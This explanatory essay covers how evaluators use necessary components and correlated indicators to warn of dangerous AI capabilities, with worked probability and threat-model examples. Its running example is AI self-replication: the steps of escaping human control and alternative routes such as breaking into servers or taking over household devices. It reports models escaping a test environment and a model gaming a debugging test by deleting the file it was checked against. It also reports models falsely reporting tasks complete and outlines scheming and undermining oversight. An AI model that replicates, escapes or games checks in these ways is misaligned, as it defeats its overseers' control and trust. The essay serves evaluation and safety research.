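# Necessary components and correlated indicators as early warnings of dangerous AI capabilities

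## Two reasons to treat a task as an early warning

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause or enable severe harm, such as replicating itself without permission or helping a novice make a weapon. When AI developers and government institutes test new models for dangerous capabilities, they often use an early-warning task, which is easier or safer than the dangerous task itself. They treat the result as a sign that the dangerous capability is absent, near or present.

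A task like this might be informative for two reasons. The model may need the ability that the task measures in order to do the harmful thing, or that ability may have improved alongside the dangerous one in earlier models without being part of it. It matters which reason a test relies on, because evaluators can draw different conclusions from each and different things can go wrong. Some test designers appeal to both.

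### Why evaluators do not simply test the real thing

Running the real task can do harm. If an agent, meaning an AI model that carries out many steps on its own with software tools, copied itself across the open internet during a test, the evaluators would have caused the incident they were worried about. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Carter Musheno of the Washington think tank CSIS recounts the incident in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). He concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and that after such failures they should not try to.

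Even a list of exam questions can be hazardous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). The team left out the most sensitive knowledge because a public collection of it would help attackers. Experts flagged questions for removal, and the team had the rest checked against US export controls.

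Testing a capability directly can also be expensive. To find out whether models can write usable laboratory protocols, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, scored written protocols on a 10-point rubric, where anything below five lacks an essential component. It tested only a selection in a laboratory to check the scores (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). This is a sensible way to save money, but results on written protocols can differ from results in the laboratory. The institute found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Musheno compares this with a laboratory trial of 153 participants, which found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage procedure.

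The real task may also be too hard for every existing model. All of them then score zero, and the scores can't show whether a model is one release away from success or ten. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), successive models tried to break into a practice server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Leaving out refusals, OpenAI's GPT-5 failed in all 47 attempts and GPT-5.1 in all 85. GPT-5.4, which came out four months after GPT-5.1, succeeded in a third of its attempts. But the older models were already breaking into the server at high rates, so a test of that step alone would have shown that they could already do part of the task.

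Finally, the people who act on test results want advance notice. Shevlane (2023), writing for Google DeepMind in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, argued that developers who find a new risk early can still decide whether to continue training, whether and how to release the model, and how tightly to secure it. The lead time is the interval between the warning and the arrival of the dangerous capability, and evaluators can measure it in months or in training effort. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) distinguishes three cases: the lead time may be long enough to act in, it may be so short that the dangerous capability arrives before the next scheduled test, or the tested ability and the dangerous one may arrive together.

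An early-warning task can err in two ways, and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) stresses that both are harmful. In a miss, the model has the dangerous capability but the task raises no alarm, and a developer may release the model because of that result. In a false alarm, the task raises an alarm although the model lacks the capability. The developer then restricts a useful model unnecessarily, and people may distrust the test when a real risk emerges.

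### An agent that copies itself

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues studied a cluster of abilities they named autonomous replication and adaptation: acquiring resources, making copies, and coping with new obstacles. An agent with these abilities could, for example, copy itself to rented servers and keep running there without its developer's permission. The researchers thought that once a system had these abilities, it might become much harder to put bounds on what else it could do.

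To choose an early-warning task for this, evaluators need a threat model, which is a description of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what the AI system contributes. Where the worry is human misuse, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends starting from the possible attackers and their motives, and asking how much the AI system would add to the tools they already have. In the copying example the actor is the agent itself. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests for this capability, divides the work into four parts:

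- getting hold of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- obtaining the money or computing power to run a copy;
- installing the copy on a new machine;
- keeping it running and out of human control.

The institute tests these parts separately, with simulated banks and cloud providers where it can, and does not test the whole chain.

### From score to ability, and from ability to danger

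Suppose evaluators ask the agent to rent a server from a mock cloud provider, and it fails. To conclude that the agent cannot replicate, they must first infer from the failed task that it cannot obtain computing power. They must then infer that, without this ability, it cannot copy itself to new machines.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers try to anticipate dangerous capabilities. Developers work out how future systems could cause harm, pick "precursor" capabilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, design tasks that stand in for the precursors, and try to get current models to do those tasks. If a model succeeds, they stop until they have sufficient precautions in place. The paper treats it as one assumption of this procedure that the tasks are a good measure of the precursors, and as a separate assumption that the precursors are necessary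 for the dangerous capabilities.

A score can understate a model's ability if elicitation is poor, meaning that the evaluators' prompting, tools and further training don't bring out the model's best performance. The AI Security Institute saw models report tasks as complete without having done anything, refuse to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation, and skip steps that seemed ethically dubious. A score can also be too high. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model can get a WMDP question right by guessing or by ruling out the wrong answers. They also cite a debugging test that compared the model's output with the contents of a file. The model got a nearly perfect score by deleting the file and submitting nothing.

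Evaluators can fix much of this with better elicitation and cleaner tests. But they could know exactly how well an agent rents servers and still be wrong about whether it can replicate, because they have to infer the danger from the ability. That inference is the main subject from here on. Barnett and Thiergart are sceptical of it. If a supposed precursor is not a prerequisite, developers may build a dangerous model without ever seeing the warning sign. They accept that a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden backdoor, but they think nobody can yet justify such orderings rigorously.

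### Components and indicators

The link, meaning the assumed relation between an early-warning task and the dangerous capability, comes in two kinds. A necessary component is an ability that a given actor must have to exercise the dangerous capability by a given route with a given set of tools. In the copying example, obtaining computing power may be a necessary component, since a copy has to run on something. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, call such abilities "but for" skills, an idea they take from the event trees that engineers draw for nuclear power safety. In their example, a burglar who wants to empty a vault needs locksmithing skill, which in turn requires a steady hand, familiarity with tools and knowledge of how locks work. More basic still, the burglar has to be able to see or feel the vault. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) adopts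 the same definition and proposes that standards bodies agree on a common list of such skills for AI.

A component is necessary only given a stated actor, route and set of tools. A burglar who has bribed an employee for the combination does not need locksmithing skills. The bribe is an alternative route, a way to the same harm that does not use the component. The copying example has several alternative routes. In the *RepliBench* tests, every model failed a simulated identity check of the kind that banks use, and the AI Security Institute reasonably counted this as a serious barrier to an agent that needs the ordinary financial system. But the agents that Air and colleagues tested did not need to pay for servers, because they broke into them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at another possible route, using cheap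 household devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes. The component would be necessary again if it were described more broadly, as getting the use of any machine by any means, but a test of renting servers would no longer cover it.

A model that has the component skills may also still fail at the whole task. The AI Security Institute explicitly does not claim that a model which passes every part of *RepliBench* could replicate from start to finish. Zhou and Freeman found that small models can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them, while stronger models can complete a simplified version from start to finish. They expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its historical rate, which would mean a lead time of months.

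A correlated indicator, such as a general programming score, is a measure that has tended to rise with the dangerous capability across models but is not a required part of it. According to the AI Security Institute, the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person an hour or more, and by mid-2025 the best models completed over 40%. On a set of 11 *RepliBench* evaluations, which test replication skills, the best model of early 2023 also scored under 5%, and by the summer of 2025 two models scored over 60%. Someone who tracked only the programming score could reasonably have guessed that replication skills were improving. This is weak evidence, however, because nearly everything that evaluators measured in those years went up.

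One explanation for such joint movement is a general capability factor, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across many benchmarks. If larger and better-trained models improve at most things together, a programming score will track replication skill even where replication requires little programming. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a common cause like this could produce the warning sign and the dangerous capability at the same time. So even if a general factor makes an indicator track a dangerous capability, the indicator may not rise first.

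### Where the two kinds run together

A necessary component can also be a correlated indicator, and programming is probably both. An agent needs some programming skill to install a copy of itself on a new server unaided, so that minimum level of skill is a necessary component. A difficult benchmark measures skill well above the minimum, where a higher score is only an indicator.

The "unaided" condition can also change. Shevlane notes that an AI system need not supply every ingredient of a harm, since people or other AI systems can provide some. Gekker and colleagues consider a case where the attackers are software developers at a power plant or similar facility. General programming skill is not a critical capability for the model in this case, because the attackers already have it.

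Published tests also mix the two kinds of link. Li and colleagues write that they collected questions that "approximate or correlate with" hazardous knowledge, and that each question draws on a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of it. In their examples, research on enhancing pathogens is a precursor to making novel viruses, some chemistry questions are only close to the sensitive ones, and knowledge of the parts of a cyberweapon is a component of knowing how to build one. But they interpret the scores as if every question tested a component. They say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to put that knowledge together. The point about low scores is sound for components but much weaker for neighbours, because a model could know the dangerous material without knowing the material next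 to it.

They tested the link by comparing two models' scores on the public biology questions with their scores on 122 biology questions held back as too sensitive to publish. They made the comparison before and after "unlearning", a procedure that removes hazardous knowledge. On the public questions, one model fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and the other from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Scores on the private questions were similar to the public ones both before and after. This is evidence of correlation, from only two models and one field, but not of necessity. The same procedure also sharply cut one model's scores on introductory virology, so the public and private scores may have fallen together only because the topics are closely related.

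Mixing the two reasons matters most when a developer wants to rely on a low score. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out an inability argument, an argument that a system is safe because it cannot do what a harm would require. The template covers cyberattacks, and its evidence comes from hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. It defines suitable test tasks as those that correlate with the capability of concern. A developer can then justify a particular set of puzzles by arguing either that they resemble the necessary steps of an attack or that they strongly predict success at essential tasks. Neither argument shows that an attacker must be able to solve the puzzles, because a model might fail a puzzle that resembles a necessary step and still manage the step.

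Anyone who plans to act on an early-warning task therefore has to ask which link to trust for that decision, what could break that link as models, training methods and tools change, and how the test's designers can defend it.

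## What each kind of link lets an evaluator conclude

If a component really is necessary for a dangerous capability, an agent that lacks the component also lacks the capability. For example, if an agent needs computing power to copy itself and cannot obtain any, it cannot copy itself, however good it is at everything else. Finding that an agent has the component does not show that the agent has the capability, because an agent that can obtain computing power may still be unable to get hold of its own weights or install them.

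A correlated indicator can neither rule out a dangerous capability nor establish that a model has it. A model with a poor programming score may be much better at replication than the score suggests, and a model with an excellent score may be bad at it. An evaluator can only use the score to judge danger more or less likely. How much the score should change that judgment depends on how closely programming scores and replication ability were correlated in earlier models, and on whether the new model resembles them.

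### Ruling a capability out

BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, describes two kinds of test that researchers use to trace the causes of events. In a "hoop test", failure rules out an explanation but success gives it only some support. In a "smoking gun" test, success strongly supports the explanation and failure only weakens it. A test of a necessary component is a hoop test. A complete run of the dangerous task in a safe replica is closer to a smoking gun test, since an agent that copies itself across a practice network has shown most of what the evaluators wanted to know, while one that fails might succeed on another attempt.

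As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a developer who clears a model because of a low score is assuming that the dangerous capability requires what the test measures, even if the test's designers claimed only that the two are correlated.

Evaluators never observe that a component is absent; they only see attempts fail. Barnett and Thiergart's second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argues that a success puts a firm lower bound on what a model can do, but that no number of failures puts an upper bound on it, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation could have been better. Their example is a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given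 several attempts.

The amount of computing power an agent may use during a test has a similar effect. Most evaluations cap it, and the UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the cap changes both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve. A model can also learn a missing skill from material it reads while it works, so Barnett and Thiergart warn that even a model that narrowly fails every component test might reach the required level in use.

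A model that lacks a necessary component of a dangerous capability also lacks the capability, but it is hard to establish that the component is missing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. That is right if ruling out a capability means proving that it is absent. When the worry is human misuse, evaluators can often settle for less than proof, because they need to elicit a model's abilities only as well as the likely attackers could. They have no such benchmark when the worry is an AI system acting on its own, since the system may be able to use abilities that no human tester found.

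### Several components on one route

Most routes to a serious harm have more than one necessary component, and a model usually succeeds at each some of the time. An evaluator who knows how often the model succeeds at each component can calculate limits on how often it could complete the whole route.

Write p₁, p₂, … pₙ for the chances that an agent manages each of the n components in a given attempt. The chance that it manages all of them then lies between two bounds:

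max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ chance of managing all n ≤ min(p₁, p₂, … pₙ)

An agent's chance of completing the route is at most its lowest component chance, because every successful attempt has to get past the hardest step. It is at least 1 minus the sum of the failure chances, or 0 if that sum exceeds 1. Suppose an agent succeeds at three components with chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Its failure chances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, which add up to 1. If no two failures occur in the same attempt, every attempt fails somewhere and the agent never completes the route. If every attempt that gets past the third component also gets past the other two, the agent completes the route 30% of the time. The component scores alone are compatible with any completion chance from 0 to 0.3.

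If the three components were independent, meaning that success at one did not change the chance of success at another, the chance of success at all three would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. People often multiply like this without saying that they are assuming independence.

The upper bound holds for any component that the route really requires, even if the evaluators have overlooked others, but the lower bound holds only if the list of components is complete. If an agent had a 0.9 chance of managing each of three components, the formula would give at least a 0.7 chance of managing all three, but the agent might still fail to put the steps together, as the small models that Zhou and Freeman tested did. It is therefore easier to use component scores to put an upper limit on the danger than to demonstrate it.

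Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, give a simple case in which multiplying the success rates of separate steps can greatly underestimate the chance of completing them all. In their example, a hidden condition holds in a fraction r of an agent's campaigns, where a campaign is a series of attempts at the same task. The agent succeeds at everything when the condition holds and at nothing otherwise. An evaluator who tests two steps separately, each from a fresh start, finds that each succeeds with chance r. Multiplying gives r² as the chance of completing both, but the true chance is r. If r is 10%, the estimate is 1%, which is too low by a factor of ten. Such a condition is plausible for AI agents, which may, for example, either refuse a whole task or accept all of it. The paper notes that reliability engineers face the same limit. When nothing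 is assumed about how failures depend on each other, testing the parts separately gives no better guarantee than testing the whole.

Evaluators can avoid assuming that steps are independent by measuring how often an agent succeeds at each step once the earlier ones have succeeded. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a version of this called the milestone method, in which evaluators divide a task into ordered milestones, start the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates. The multiplication is exact if the prepared starting points resemble the situations the agent would reach by itself and the agent has to pass the milestones in that order.

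In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on ten harmless multi-step tasks that agents, mostly running GPT-4o, could sometimes complete. For each task, they compared the success rate over 100 full runs with the method's estimate from 100 samples at each milestone. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent gave the right answer at every milestone in order, the method worked well, and the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. When they counted any run that ended with the right answer, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently estimated too low because the agents had reached the answer in ways the milestones did not describe.

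Højmark and colleagues had picked tasks whose steps depended strongly on each other, which should have favoured the method. Their result affects the upper bound as well as the product. If an agent can get round a component that it has a 0.3 chance of completing, its chance of completing the whole task can exceed 0.3. Someone using that bound to show that a model is safe could therefore underestimate what the model can do.

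Repeated attempts are a further problem, because an attacker or a runaway agent would not stop after one. In the original milestone study, two early Gemini models failed all ten unaided attempts at each of the four milestones of the task "Implement paper". The researchers estimated that the chance of completing the task in one full trial was below one in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same forty failures to ask how many attempts an agent could make while an evaluator remained 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing was at most 1%. They counted every try at a single milestone as an attempt.

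The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If it has to start over after each failure, the forty failures cover 185 attempts. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, they cover only ten. When the chances are small, the risk in the first case grows in proportion to the number of attempts. In the second case, for a task with four milestones, it grows roughly as the fourth power, so doubling the attempts multiplies the risk by about sixteen. Both figures assume that there is no alternative route and no hidden common condition. Even under these assumptions, a record without a single success may guarantee little about an agent that can save its progress.

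### How a result changes the odds

Neither kind of test gives certainty in practice, but evaluators can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a result should change their estimate of the probability that a model is dangerous. They need to know the probability of danger before the test (the prior) and how often dangerous and harmless models get each result.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose an institute tests 1,000 models, of which 100 have the dangerous capability and 900 are harmless. Its test of a necessary component is passed by 95% of the dangerous models and 40% of the harmless ones. Every dangerous model has the component, so the 5% that fail are models whose ability the testers failed to bring out. If some models could reach the dangerous capability without the component, the 95% would be lower. The institute also has a correlated indicator, on which 80% of dangerous models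 and 15% of harmless ones score high.

| Result | Dangerous models with this result | Harmless models with this result | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the component test | 5 | 540 | 0.9% |
| Passes the component test | 95 | 360 | 21% |
| Scores low on the indicator | 20 | 765 | 2.5% |
| Scores high on the indicator | 80 | 135 | 37% |

The last column shows the share of models with each result that are dangerous. For a failed component test, this is 5 ÷ 545, or 0.9%.

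With these numbers, the component test is better for clearing a model. Failing it lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 0.9%, and the institute misses only 5 of the 100 dangerous models, compared with 20 using the indicator. The indicator is better for raising an alarm. A high score raises the chance of danger to 37%, while passing the component test raises it only to 21%, because 360 harmless models also pass. Component tests often have this weakness because many components are ordinary skills harmless models also have, such as installing software.

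This pattern depends on the assumed percentages, though, and a different pair of tests could reverse it. If only 5% of harmless models had the component, passing the component test would be much stronger evidence of danger than a high score on this indicator. If poor elicitation hid the component in a third of the dangerous models, failing the test would be weaker evidence that a model is harmless than a low score on the indicator. An evaluator needs the percentages for the actual tests, which are hard to get for the most severe capabilities because there are few or no models known to be dangerous to test.

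The prior matters just as much. If half of all models were dangerous, a model that failed the same component test would have a 7.7% chance of being dangerous, and one with a low indicator score would have a 19% chance. The same score on the same test may be much less reassuring than it was two years ago if the new model is more capable in every other respect.

Passing the component test adds to the evidence from a high indicator score only to the extent that a high-scoring model could have failed it. If the two results were independent among dangerous models and also among harmless ones, a model that passed the component test and scored high on the indicator would have a 58% chance of being dangerous. But a general capability factor could drive both results. In the extreme case, every model with a high indicator score would pass the component test, and the chance would stay at the 37% that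 the indicator gives alone.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes to handle such dependence with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which each link carries a probability. Test results inform individual points in the network, which are then combined to estimate overall risk. The paper concludes that no single benchmark can settle whether a model has crossed an intolerable level of risk. Building the network also forces its designers to write down what they assume about each link, but it doesn't give them good probabilities where none are available.

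### How much notice each link gives

The discussion so far has covered whether an existing model is dangerous. An early warning should also come before a dangerous model exists, but neither a necessary component nor a correlated indicator guarantees that it will.

A model cannot exercise a capability before it has all the necessary components, so each component arrives no later than the capability, though it may arrive at the same time. If a model lacks only one component of a route to a dangerous capability, and needs nothing else, it gains the capability as soon as it gains that component, so a test for the component gives no advance warning. This is a problem because the absence of that component is what keeps the model safe today. Components that arrive earlier give more warning, but many harmless models also have them, so tests for them produce false alarms.

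An indicator can have a near-perfect correlation with a dangerous capability across models whether it rises before, at the same time as, or after that capability, so correlation alone doesn't establish which rises first.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, shows this with 30 tiny language models trained with identical settings apart from the random starting point. Howe recorded when each model learned to copy, which means recognising that a sequence appeared earlier in the text and predicting that it will continue as before. Two signals each ranked the runs almost perfectly by when this happened, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is perfect. The first was the formation of a simpler mechanism that copying builds on, which attends to the immediately preceding piece of text. It gave a median of 975 training steps of notice, about 15% of the run. The second was a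 drop in the model's overall prediction error, which gave 50 steps of notice and came when the model was already learning to copy.

The same experiment shows that a model can have a component of a capability without having the capability itself. Howe invented a language in which attending to the preceding piece of text was useful in itself, and trained ten models in a way that kept them from learning to copy. All ten still learned to attend to the preceding piece of text, so an evaluator watching only for that mechanism would have raised ten false alarms. When Howe also required an early improvement in copying at the same point, the false alarms disappeared. However, the models were very small, and copying is a harmless ability whose inner workings researchers already understood. For most dangerous capabilities, nobody knows what mechanism to look for.

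Barnett and Thiergart distinguish three cases of timing. In each, a developer tests for a precursor at intervals and, whenever a test doesn't find it, assumes it can safely continue until the next test.

In the intended case, a scheduled test catches the precursor in time for the developer to put safeguards in place before the dangerous capability appears. In the middle case, the precursor appears first, but the dangerous capability follows before the next test. In the worst case, the two appear together or the expected precursor never appears.

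More frequent testing can fix the middle case, but not the case without a gap. If the gap is eight months and the developer tests every six, at least one test falls inside the gap, but it may leave only two months to act. A developer can count on notice equal to the gap minus the interval between tests. If safeguards take three months to build, this developer would have to test at least every five months.

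*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains that evaluations cannot run constantly, so developers set a safety buffer, measured either in months or in "effective compute" (training effort adjusted for better methods). They then choose a test result that should mean a model is still at least one buffer away from the dangerous capability. To choose that result, they need to know the size of the gap between it and the capability, which they cannot learn just from knowing that a component is necessary or that an indicator is correlated. Barnett and Thiergart add that a developer could cross the gap without using more raw computing power, through better algorithms or improvements made after training.

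In the worst case, a common cause could make a precursor and the dangerous capability appear together, so the precursor would give no warning. Suppose better long-range planning were all that models lacked for both. Every earlier model would have neither and every later model would have both, so the two would be strongly correlated, but the precursor would never appear first. The same can happen with a component that really is necessary. A better elicitation method can also be the common cause, since it can raise scores on the precursor and the dangerous task on the same day.

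The argument shows that nobody can take a gap for granted, but gaps may still be common. In Howe's study, the simpler mechanism also formed before copying in three families of publicly released models, and agents broke into Air and colleagues' practice server well before any of them could set up a copy there. But evaluators have to measure the gap for each pair of abilities, and a gap in past models is only a guide to the gap in the next model.

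The lack of a gap between the warning sign and the dangerous capability matters more for some threats than for others. If the worry is misuse by customers, a developer can still find the capability by testing the finished model thoroughly, and can decide not to release the model. If the worry is that the model might act against its developer, a test of the finished model could come too late, because training the model and using it internally may already be dangerous.

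### Bova and colleagues' model of detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put numbers on late detection. They imagine that every model has a true level of danger, yₜ, on a single scale, and that evaluators have tests for different levels on the same scale. The estimate of a model's danger, ŷ, is the highest level that any test detects:

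ŷ = sup{y : M(y) = 1}

M(y) = 1 means the tests have detected danger at level y, and "sup" means the highest such level. The mathematical model assumes that tests aimed above the AI's true level never detect danger, so there are no false alarms and the estimate can be too low but not too high.

How far it falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests, r(y), which is the rate at which they detect danger around level y. The probability that the estimate comes out no higher than some level y is

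F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y up to yₜ.

The integral adds up the sensitivity between y and the model's true level. The larger this total, the less likely it is that every test in that range misses. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate soon settles at about 1/k below the truth on average. Suppose a model is two units past a threshold a government cares about. With k = 0.5, the probability that evaluators fail to notice this is exp(−1), or about 37%. With k = 2, it is exp(−4), or about 2%.

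In one simulation by Bova and colleagues, the danger scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. With weak but even testing, evaluators have just under a 10% chance of never noticing that models have crossed the threshold. If the tests become much less sensitive above level 6, because nobody has built tests for worse dangers, the chance rises to 40%. But if evaluators test only above the threshold, they do not see models approaching it and have no time to prepare. The researchers therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe levels.

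The single scale makes the mathematics manageable, but it is the model's most doubtful assumption. It assumes that AI systems always pass through the lower levels before the higher ones, an order that Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can guarantee. Real systems can be strong at hacking and weak at biology, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the greatest risks come from combinations of capabilities. They considered applying the model to published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test frontier AI systems, but found it hard to infer r(y) from the results and left a full case study to later work. They also left open the companion estimate, an upper bound on how dangerous a system could be, which a developer would need to clear that system.

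## How necessary components are derived from a threat model

To show that a dangerous capability requires some component, an evaluator has to start from a threat model and work backwards from the harm to the abilities an actor would need. Test scores can't show this. Hooker and a co-author at the AI company Cohere similarly argue that, to judge whether AI increases biological risk, researchers need both a sound threat model and a robust way to test it. They found many existing studies speculative or limited in method.

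### Working backwards from a harm

The derivation has five steps:

1. State the harm, the actor who would cause it and the tools this actor has.
2. List the routes by which the actor could cause the harm.
3. Split each route into steps.
4. Ask of each step whether the route would still work without it, and strike out the step if it would.
5. Keep only the steps that every route shares.

Whatever remains is a necessary component, provided that the list of routes is complete. Write R₁, R₂, … Rₖ for the sets of steps left on each of the k routes after step 4. The set of necessary components, N, is their intersection:

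N = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₖ

Adding a route to the threat model can remove steps from N, the set of steps common to every route, but can't add any. An evaluator who forgets a whole route may therefore call a step necessary when it isn't, and then clear a model that can't perform that step but could succeed by the forgotten route. Forgetting a step on one route is less serious, because at worst the evaluator misses a possible test.

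In the copying example, the harm might be that an agent, without human help, keeps copies of itself running on machines its developer does not control. The wording of the harm affects which components are necessary. If the harm were only that many unsupervised instances of the agent were running, the agent would not need a copy of its own weights, because it could copy its supporting software and keep sending requests to its developer's servers.

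When the threat comes from people, the actor matters just as much. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) describe each biological scenario by its actor, target and "vector", meaning the type of agent and method. They keep the target fixed and vary the actor from a novice with basic science training to a state programme. The novice scenario corresponds to the lower biological thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. What the model has to contribute depends on what the actor already knows, as in Gekker and colleagues' power-plant case.

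For the copying example, steps 2 and 3 give a small tree:

```
Copies of the agent keep running outside its developer's control
AND
├── Get the model's weights
├── Get the use of a machine
│   OR
│   ├── Rent a server
│   │   AND
│   │   ├── Get money
│   │   └── Pass an identity check
│   ├── Break into a server
│   └── Take over household devices
├── Install the copy
└── Keep copies running
```

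The agent must manage every branch under an "and" but only one under an "or". Money is therefore necessary on the renting branch but not overall. Step 4 may prune the renting branch further, since an agent does not have to pass an identity check if it finds a provider that doesn't require one.

On every route, the agent must get the weights, install the copy and keep copies running. It must also get the use of a machine, but it could do that through any of several different skills. To show that an agent can't get the use of a machine, evaluators must show that it fails at all of them.

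Anterola and colleagues give a formula for a stage with alternative routes. If the routes succeed independently of one another, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of renting a server, a 30% chance of breaking into one and a 5% chance of taking over enough household devices. If these chances are independent, its chance of getting a machine by at least one of these routes is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 40%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 30% to 45%. An evaluator who mistook renting for a necessary component would set far too low a ceiling, 10%, on the agent's chance of replicating.

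The hardest part is knowing that no route is missing. One technique is to divide the possibilities into cases that are logically exhaustive. For example, the owner of a machine either agrees to the agent's using it or does not. This makes the "or" complete, but routes can still be missing within a case, because "without the owner's agreement" covers many methods, some of which nobody has thought of. Zhou and Freeman published their work on household devices in 2026, after the AI Security Institute had designed its replication tests. Anyone who had derived the components from a list of rented and hacked servers would then have had to check them again.

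### "But for" skills and graded zones

Pistillo and Stix want developers to draw up such breakdowns before a model reaches a dangerous capability, and to tell government institutes when they find one of the components. Pistillo and Stix take their "but for" skills from event trees, which start with an initiating fault and follow the success or failure of each safeguard. The tree above works backwards from the harm instead.

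They arrange the skills in graded zones that lead up to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their example is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. In the early zones, a model can reason about itself and about other people's ability to affect it. Further along, it can reason that its goals differ from other people's and that it needs to undermine their oversight. Beyond that, it can achieve goals covertly or lie about its abilities, and at the far end it can game evaluations without anyone noticing. They intend the order to be causal, and argue that a model can't reason about the need to undermine oversight if it can't reason that anyone can influence it.

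This is useful because it turns a vague danger into claims that people can dispute one at a time. But a gradient doesn't show which capabilities are alternatives to each other. Lying about one's abilities and faking good behaviour in tests are in the same zone, although a model might manage one without the other, and a model that can do neither might still hide its goals in some other way. Pistillo and Stix offer the example only as an illustration and recommend a more detailed network of causal connections. That network would need to mark which connections are alternatives.

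They contrast the skills they identify with the thresholds in companies' safety policies, which they describe as levels of capability and not necessarily as causally related skills. The threshold texts that Anterola and colleagues collected support this description. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks is a level of added harm. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, so neither ability is a necessary component of reaching it. An evaluator who finds that a model is below such a level learns how far it has come on some scale, but not which missing ability holds it back.

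By 2024, the companies had also begun to list smaller skills. Pistillo and Stix count eight simpler precursors to autonomy in Anthropic's documents, including accumulating resources and deceiving people, and seven in OpenAI's, including programming and self-improvement. They regard these lists as a start. But some entries would be removed at step 4. For example, an agent can copy itself without improving itself, so self-improvement is a necessary component only of autonomy that includes it.

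*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, Pistillo's later paper, sets out the objection that nobody can produce a good list of such skills or keep it up to date. Researchers understand AI capabilities poorly, new ones appear quickly, and experts may never agree on which skills lead to catastrophe. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually takes about three years to develop a standard, so a standard list of skills could be obsolete by the time it is finished. It might be easier to clarify the thresholds that companies already have, for instance by defining what counts as "meaningfully improved" assistance with a weapon.

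Pistillo replies that experts can start with the parts they agree on and update the list regularly. Companies could reach a first agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and leave the formal standard for later. SERT, a standard that a smaller consortium developed before ISO adopted it, is a precedent. He adds that the attempt would improve people's threat models even if the list stayed incomplete.

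The reply deals well with the problem of speed but is only half right about incompleteness. A list can leave out some components and still be useful, but agreement among experts doesn't prevent errors if they have all overlooked the same route. Regular updates should therefore focus on new routes, and a single new route may be enough to justify removing a component that everyone had accepted.

### Four meanings of "necessary"

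People who call an ability necessary may mean any of four things:

- It is necessary by definition if nothing would count as the dangerous capability without it. An agent that never gets a copy running has not replicated.
- It is necessary by physical causation if the result cannot happen without it. A running copy needs a processor and electricity.
- It is necessary in practice if a particular actor cannot manage without it, given the time, money and tools available. An agent that must pay through ordinary banks has to get past their identity checks.
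- It is necessary for learning if training does not produce the dangerous capability until it has produced the component. Barnett and Thiergart's example of basic programming coming before hidden backdoors belongs here.

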